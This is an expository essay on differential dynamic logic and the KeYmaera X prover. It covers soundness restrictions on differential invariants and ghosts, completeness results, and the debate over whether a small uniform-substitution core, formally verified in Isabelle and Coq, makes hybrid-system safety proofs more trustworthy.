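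The differential of θ ≠ η is (θ)′ = (η)′, because two quantities that change at different rates can meet. For example, let x start at 0 and follow x′ = 1, and take the condition x ≠ 5. The rates are 1 for x and 0 for the number 5. If the differential were (θ)′ ≠ (η)′, DI would prove that x is never 5, even though x reaches 5 at time 5. Under the actual definition, the proof would require 1 = 0, so it fails.

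The second restriction is that the ghost equation in DG has to be linear in y. As the previous section showed, a nonlinear equation can end the motion early, which can make a false safety claim provable. For example, the solutions of y′ = y² + 1 are shifted copies of the tangent function, and all end before time π, whatever the initial value of y. If this equation is combined with x′ = 1 and x starts at 0, then x < 4 holds after every run of the combined system. Without the restriction, DG could then be used to prove x < 4 for x′ = 1 alone, where it is false.

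A linear ghost can't cut the solution short in this way. Over any finite stretch of the original solution, a(x) and b(x) are continuous and therefore bounded, so a standard existence theorem gives a solution for y over the whole stretch. Removing a ghost, by contrast, is sound whatever its equation.

### The car

The formula for the car can now be proved in a few lines. It was

v ≥ 2 ∧ b > 0 → [(control; motion)∗] v ≥ 0

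where control sets the acceleration a to −b or 5, and motion is x′ = v, v′ = a with evolution domain v ≥ 0.

1. Put v ≥ 0 for p(x̄) in the induction axiom. The condition holds at the start because v ≥ 2, which leaves [(control; motion)∗] (v ≥ 0 → [control; motion] v ≥ 0).
2. By generalization it is enough to prove v ≥ 0 → [control; motion] v ≥ 0 in all states.
3. The sequence axiom splits the program: [control][motion] v ≥ 0.
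4. Generalization removes the controller and leaves [motion] v ≥ 0.
5. This is an instance of DW, because v ≥ 0 is the evolution domain.

The model includes the assumption that the velocity stays nonnegative, so the proof does not use b > 0 or the values −b and 5. The proof would also work for a controller that set a to −1000.

A claim about position is harder to prove. While the train from the first section brakes, its motion follows z′ = v and v′ = −b. Suppose it also satisfies v² ≤ 2b(m − z), which means that it can still stop before m. The differentials of the two sides are 2v·v′ and −2b·z′, and substituting the equations of motion turns both into −2bv. By DI, the condition stays true during braking. Since v² is never negative and b is positive, the condition implies z ≤ m.

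### Relative completeness

Completeness, the converse of soundness, would mean that the calculus proves every valid dL formula. dL is too expressive for any sound and effective calculus to do this (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026, *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*). Platzer instead proves relative completeness, which means that the calculus can derive every valid dL formula if it may use all valid formulas of some base logic as premises.

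The base logic must express everything dL can, and the calculus must be able to prove the translation correct for formulas of the form ⟨x′ = e⟩G. Earlier work had identified two such logics, the first-order logic of differential equations and discrete dynamic logic, which has no differential equations. Combining programs with motion therefore adds no difficulty of its own, since a perfect method for either the continuous or the discrete part could prove everything about hybrid systems.

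The case of loops illustrates the proof. Suppose F → [β∗]G is valid. A proof by induction needs an invariant, and [β∗]G is itself one, because if G holds no matter how many more rounds are run, that remains true after one round. Let φ be its translation into the base logic. It remains to prove F → φ, φ → [β]φ and φ → G, which are all simpler than the original formula. This guarantees that an invariant exists, but it doesn't help much in finding one that a person could read.

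The older calculus with axiom schemata was already relatively complete, but the new one might not have been. A completeness proof needs particular instances of the axioms, and uniform substitution does not allow some instances. Platzer calls an axiom surjective if uniform substitution can derive every instance of the corresponding schema from it. He shows that an axiom is surjective if it contains only program symbols and predicates of the form p(x̄), because replacing these symbols introduces no free variables and so the substitution cannot clash. This covers the axioms for duality, choice, sequence, iteration, K and induction.

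The assignment axiom isn't surjective, since replacements for p(x) clash when they mention x outside the argument. Platzer uses it to derive [x := f]p(x̄) ↔ ∀x (x = f → p(x̄)), in which any formula can replace p(x̄). A clash then occurs only when the replacement for f mentions x, and renaming the variable avoids it.

The Barcan schema, ∀x [α]φ → [α]∀x φ, was another obstacle, because the 2012 completeness proof relied on it. The first section used a program that writes x to show why no single formula can replace the schema. The schema also fails for some programs that only read x. Let α be the test ?(y = x²) and φ the formula y = x². The left side is always true, because the test passes only when φ holds. But the right side is false for x = 2 and y = 4, because the test passes and y = x² is false for most values of x. Platzer therefore adapts his completeness proof for games, which doesn't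 use the schema, and argues that US can derive every instance the proof needs.

### Completeness without a base logic

For some kinds of statement, later work needs no base logic. An invariant of a differential equation is a condition that stays true once it is true. Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, and Abou El Wafa and Platzer both cite earlier results that dL is complete for invariants, meaning that if a condition stated in real arithmetic is an invariant of a polynomial differential equation, dL can prove that it is. To prove a safety condition that isn't itself an invariant, someone still has to find a stronger condition that is.

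The two 2026 papers extend completeness to statements that are robust, meaning roughly that they don't depend on infinitely precise values. The formula −x² ≥ x², which is true only at x = 0, is an extreme example of one that isn't robust. Abou El Wafa and Platzer define a fragment of dL in which claims use strict inequalities such as x > 0 and assumptions use weak ones such as x ≥ 0. Instead of testing whether x equals v, a controller has to test whether x is within, say, 0.1 of v, as it would with a real sensor. Within a reachability fragment of this logic, dL proves every true statement that a hybrid system can reach some goal, even with no limit on how long the system runs or how often it repeats its loops.

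Platzer and Qian study the safety of polynomial differential equations over bounded time, with bounded sets of initial and safe states. A system is robustly safe in their sense if every trajectory from the initial set, including its boundary, starts in the safe set, possibly on its edge, and is strictly inside it at all later times. They prove that dL is complete for this property and give an algorithm that finds a proof whenever one exists.

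The result can be used for loops because it allows a start on the edge of the safe set. In Platzer and Qian's example, a cart must stay between −2 and 2. It moves at a speed of at most 1 for up to half a second per round, and turns back once it has reached 1 or −1. The natural invariant includes the position −2 with velocity 1, which is on the edge, though the cart immediately moves inward from there. Earlier completeness results didn't apply because they required some distance between the initial states and the unsafe ones. Platzer and Qian handle the first moments symbolically and the rest of the time with numerical approximations, since approximations alone aren't enough to distinguish a point on the edge from one just outside it. Dropping robustness altogether would be hard, since they note that exact completeness would also make the bounded Skolem-Pisot problem decidable.

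## Does a small core make a safety proof more trustworthy?

The soundness theorems in the previous sections are about the calculus, but an engineer relies on a program that implements it, and programs contain mistakes. The main practical argument for uniform substitution is that it leaves less code in which a mistake could lead to a false safety claim. In the 2015 paper, Platzer admits that users have to combine several axioms to get the effect of one old rule, but still considers the change "a net win for hybrid systems".

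### The argument

Platzer and his co-authors develop the argument over several texts. It has four premises:

1. A proof is only as reliable as the code that can accept it.
2. If only the core can produce theorems, a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot prove a falsehood.
3. One concrete formula is easier to check than an algorithm that accepts infinitely many formulas, which is how Platzer describes an axiom schema in the 2016 article.
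4. Only uniform substitution and renaming need to know which variables an expression reads and writes, so programmers have to get these subtleties right only there.

The premise about tactics describes the design of LCF, a prover that Robin Milner presented in 1972. It does not depend on uniform substitution and can also hold for a prover whose core contains schemata.

### Core and tactics in KeYmaera X

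In KeYmaera X, only the core can change a proof. A proof starts as an object with the conjecture as its open goal, and the core transforms it until no goals are left. Mitsch and Platzer (2020) count 54 axioms and five proof rules written as concrete formulas in this core in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*. The core also contains uniform substitution, renaming, and rules for propositional logic, which are written in ordinary program code for speed. About 400 tactics are outside the core.

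Assignments show how tactics and the core work together. To prove [x := 2][x := x + 1] x ≥ 3, a tactic can replace the old x with 2, which leaves [x := 2 + 1] x ≥ 3. This does not work for [x := 2][x′ = x] x ≥ 2, because the differential equation needs x as a variable, so the tactic has to keep x = 2 as an assumption. An early version of the tactic inspected the formula to choose a method, but this was too error-prone. The current version tries substitution first and uses the assumption if the core rejects the substitution. In KeYmaera, the corresponding decision is part of the code that has to be correct.

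Mistakes outside the core are also easier to notice. A test will show that a proof has stopped working, but nobody is likely to notice that a prover has begun to accept a false formula. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless failure outside the core in an annual competition. Given hints, KeYmaera X proved 96 of 141 problems about nonlinear differential equations in 2025, but only 56 in 2026. After a change to its command-line interface, the prover no longer fell back on full automation when a user's tactic failed.

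KeYmaera illustrates the danger of schemata. The prover automatically extends its rules to goals with further assumptions. This is harmless for the choice rule but can be unsound for loops. Take the false claim

x = 0 → [(x := x + 1)∗] x ≤ 1

with x ≤ 1 as the loop invariant. The induction step should require x ≤ 1 → [x := x + 1] x ≤ 1 in all states, which fails at x = 1. If the prover carried the assumption x = 0 into this step, the step would become true, since 0 + 1 ≤ 1, and the false claim would follow. KeYmaera prevents this with an operator that takes 788 lines of Java. Its rule for differential invariants relies on another 2,413 lines of Java and Scala. KeYmaera X has a short axiom for each of these principles, plus a few more for computing differentials.

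The implementation brings back one kind of side condition. KeYmaera X also supports games, for which the induction axiom and the vacuous axiom are unsound, so the program symbol in these axioms is marked to prevent replacing it with a game.

### What the line counts measure

In the slides for the 2015 paper, Platzer gives 65,989 lines for KeYmaera and 1,682 for KeYmaera X, or 2.5%. The KeYmaera X project page now says about 2,000. These figures are estimates of the soundness-critical code and rules, and they depend on where one draws the line. Mitsch and Platzer's later count draws it in two places and includes KeYmaeraD, an experimental prover that implements the old rules directly in Scala:

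| Lines of code | KeYmaera | KeYmaeraD | KeYmaera X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 105,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Core, parser, printer and links to arithmetic solvers | 136,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Whole prover | 182,000 | 7,000 | 64,000 |
| Rules or axioms for hybrid programs | 1,202 | 352 | 55 |
| Rules or axioms for differential equations | 322 | 241 | 122 |

On the wider count, KeYmaera X has about 5% as much critical code as KeYmaera. Some of the reduction comes from starting afresh rather than from uniform substitution, because KeYmaera extends KeY, a large prover for Java programs. The last two rows compare the calculi more directly, although they leave out about 39,000 lines of code behind KeYmaera's rules.

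KeYmaeraD is a small prover that offers little protection. The whole prover is about as long as the wider count for KeYmaera X alone, though it also does less. Users can write new proof rules anywhere in its code, and it accepts a user's solution to a differential equation without checking it. A short program is easier to read, but the protection against faulty tactics comes from isolating the core.

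The slides also compare KeYmaera X with other provers, listing 396 lines for HOL Light, 8,113 for the core of Isabelle, 20,000 for Coq and 100,000 for SpaceEx, which analyses hybrid systems by computing the states they can reach. Platzer warns that these are self-reported estimates for tools with different languages, capabilities and styles. HOL Light, for instance, implements a general logic, so a user would still have to define hybrid programs and their semantics in it.

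### Formal proofs of soundness, and a bug in renaming

A small core can still contain errors. In *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (2017), Bohrer, Rahli, Platzer and colleagues examined the calculus with Isabelle and Coq, two general-purpose programs for checking mathematical proofs. They defined the syntax and semantics of dL in both systems and proved that uniform substitution and most of the axioms are sound. They also built a dL proof checker inside each system and proved it sound.

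Some parts remained incomplete:

- Both versions cover only part of the sequent calculus that KeYmaera X builds in for speed.
- Neither has its own support for real arithmetic. Users have to leave arithmetic facts unproved or prove them separately in Isabelle or Coq.
- The Coq version proves only the easy direction of the differential ghost axiom. The direction that lets a proof add a ghost needs an existence theorem for differential equations, which the Coq library lacked.
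- The Isabelle version omits the chain rule for differentials.
- Neither version covers differential ghosts for systems of equations, which KeYmaera X supports.

The work exposed a soundness bug in KeYmaera X's bound variable renaming. This operation changes the variable that an assignment writes. In [x := e]φ, it replaces the assigned x with y and swaps x with y, and x′ with y′, throughout φ. It leaves e alone, because e refers to values before the assignment. The step is sound only if y, y′ and x′ are not free in φ, but KeYmaera X did not check x′. It could therefore turn

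[x := x′] x = x′

into

[y := x′] y = y′

The first formula is valid, because x receives the value of x′. The second is false when x′ = 1 and y′ = 2, because y becomes 1 while y′ stays 2. The assignment never changes x′, so renaming it to y′ makes the formula refer to an unrelated value. No existing code in KeYmaera X depended on the bug, and adding the missing check fixed it.

A core of about 1,700 lines, written by people who cared a great deal about soundness, still contained an exploitable error. The error was in one of the two routines that handle variables for the whole prover, where a mistake can affect many more proofs than a mistake in the side condition of one rarely used schema.

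However, the bug was in renaming, where Platzer's argument would lead one to look, because renaming was the only part of the core without a mathematical soundness proof. Bohrer and colleagues found no bug anywhere else. This is good evidence for concentrating the difficult reasoning in a few routines and proving them correct, but weaker evidence that programmers can tell a short core is right by reading it.

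Bohrer and colleagues also point out that a smaller core does not confirm the soundness proof for dL. If an axiom were false, even a perfectly programmed core would accept the false theorems that follow from it. A formal proof addresses this problem, but a verified checker inside Isabelle or Coq also requires trust in the new definitions and in the host system, whose core has 8,913 lines in Isabelle and 16,538 in Coq. Bohrer and colleagues accept this because a mistake would have to go unnoticed in several independently justified cores.

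The proofs do not cover the Scala code that users run. The embedded checkers were a step toward a verified standalone core, but in 2020 Mitsch and Platzer wrote that formal verification had not yet produced a high-performance core. The KeYmaera X developers have since proved the faster substitution algorithm sound in Isabelle.

### What lies outside the core

Real arithmetic is the largest gap. Many safety proofs end with an arithmetic formula, which KeYmaera X sends to an external solver, either Z3, Mathematica or Wolfram Engine. If the solver wrongly reports that the formula is true, the prover can certify an unsafe system. The solvers are therefore part of the code that can accept a proof, and the figure of 2,000 lines understates how much code a user has to trust. Unlike KeYmaera, however, KeYmaera X does not depend on external tools to solve differential equations correctly.

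A verified arithmetic procedure would close the gap, but Mitsch and colleagues describe it as still under development in 2026. Another option is a solver that supplies evidence for a small verified program to check. Bohrer and colleagues planned to use such a method, though they rated its performance as only comparable to that of second-tier decision procedures. Users could also run two solvers. In the 2026 competition, both Z3 and Wolfram Engine could prove most of the conditions for nonlinear systems from a different prover, HHLPy, but some were provable by only one of the two.

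The parser is a smaller concern. If it parsed a model incorrectly, the core would prove a statement about the wrong system. KeYmaera X guards against this with checksums or by printing a formula and parsing it again, and users can inspect the printed formula.

The semantics of dL must be checked differently, because every soundness proof assumes it. If it defined a program's runs differently from what engineers expect, a correct proof could still mislead them. The Isabelle and Coq versions make the definitions precise, but proofs in them cannot show that the definitions match what people intended.

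Proof terms would reduce the need to trust the core. In *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Fulton and Platzer add statements of the form e : φ, where e is an explicit record of a proof of φ. A checker can then verify the record without repeating the proof search, and a user can import a lemma without blindly trusting its author. They planned to build their checker as an extension of KeYmaera X, so it would not by itself provide a second, independent core. The checkers in Isabelle and Coq, which use proof terms inspired by this work, come closer to providing one.

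Even a flawless prover cannot guarantee that a model fits the real system. The car model from the earlier sections assumes that velocity never becomes negative, and the train model assumes a known braking power. KeYmaera X includes a method called ModelPlex, which derives conditions that the real system can check while it runs. As long as these conditions hold, the model's safety proof provably applies to the current run. If they fail, the system needs some emergency action. The software can also differ from the model, so a tool chain called VeriPhy turns hybrid systems proofs into verified machine code.

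A similar approach can work for machine-learned controllers. A safety proof covers every choice that a hybrid program leaves open, so it covers a learned controller that stays within those choices. Mitsch and Platzer list reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, among the areas where researchers have used KeYmaera X proofs to guarantee safety. The guarantee still depends on the model of the physical system.

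### Longer proofs, and the alternative of a general proof assistant

The small core makes proofs longer. In the 2015 slides, Platzer lists extra proof branches as a disadvantage, because instantiating an axiom is now a separate proof step. The computer must carry out these steps even when a tactic hides them. Mitsch and Platzer report that KeYmaera X's tactics automate more than KeYmaera did but are less efficient at searching for and checking proofs. KeYmaera X also doesn't keep track of its proof steps, so a tactic can repeat the same steps several times before it succeeds, and the developers may never notice.

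KeYmaera's older design can also be slow. It stores the whole proof tree and checks at every step which rules apply, so a single step in a large proof can take an hour. In the 2026 competition, KeYmaera X checked scripted proofs for all eight case studies, on trains, aircraft and robots, in an average of 9.2 seconds and a maximum of 31.2. The external arithmetic solver accounted for the longer times on the harder examples. On this evidence, the extra proof steps do not make checking impractically slow.

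Another approach is to define hybrid systems inside a general proof assistant and reason about them there. Bohrer and colleagues chose Isabelle and Coq partly because both are under substantial scrutiny and have existing libraries for real analysis. They also discuss VeriDrone, a Coq framework that lets users include any Coq statement in their specifications and relies on Coq's own substitution. They consider it a disadvantage that VeriDrone can't detect clashes automatically, as uniform substitution can, because detecting them requires an explicit representation of the syntax.

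Fulton and Platzer prefer a dedicated prover because new tactic languages and user interfaces are easier to try out in a smaller system. They also wanted features such as parallel proof search, which Coq's designers had not planned for.

HHL Prover is built in Isabelle and uses a modelling language with communicating parallel processes, which the hybrid programs of dL do not have. In the 2026 competition it proved 49 of 61 small design problems, while KeYmaera X proved 60 with scripts. The organizers had written the problems for dL and the HHL team had to adapt them, so the difference does not show that the Isabelle approach is weaker. The HHL tools now include HHLPy, a prover outside Isabelle with a friendlier interface and rules similar to those of dL.

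Bohrer and colleagues leave open whether it is easier to get a small core right without formal proof or to build one inside a proof assistant. Their formalizations have 14,614 lines in Isabelle and about 25,800 in Coq, and a wrong definition in them could also go unnoticed. They conclude, however, that a well-engineered core combined with several formal soundness proofs is better than either approach alone.
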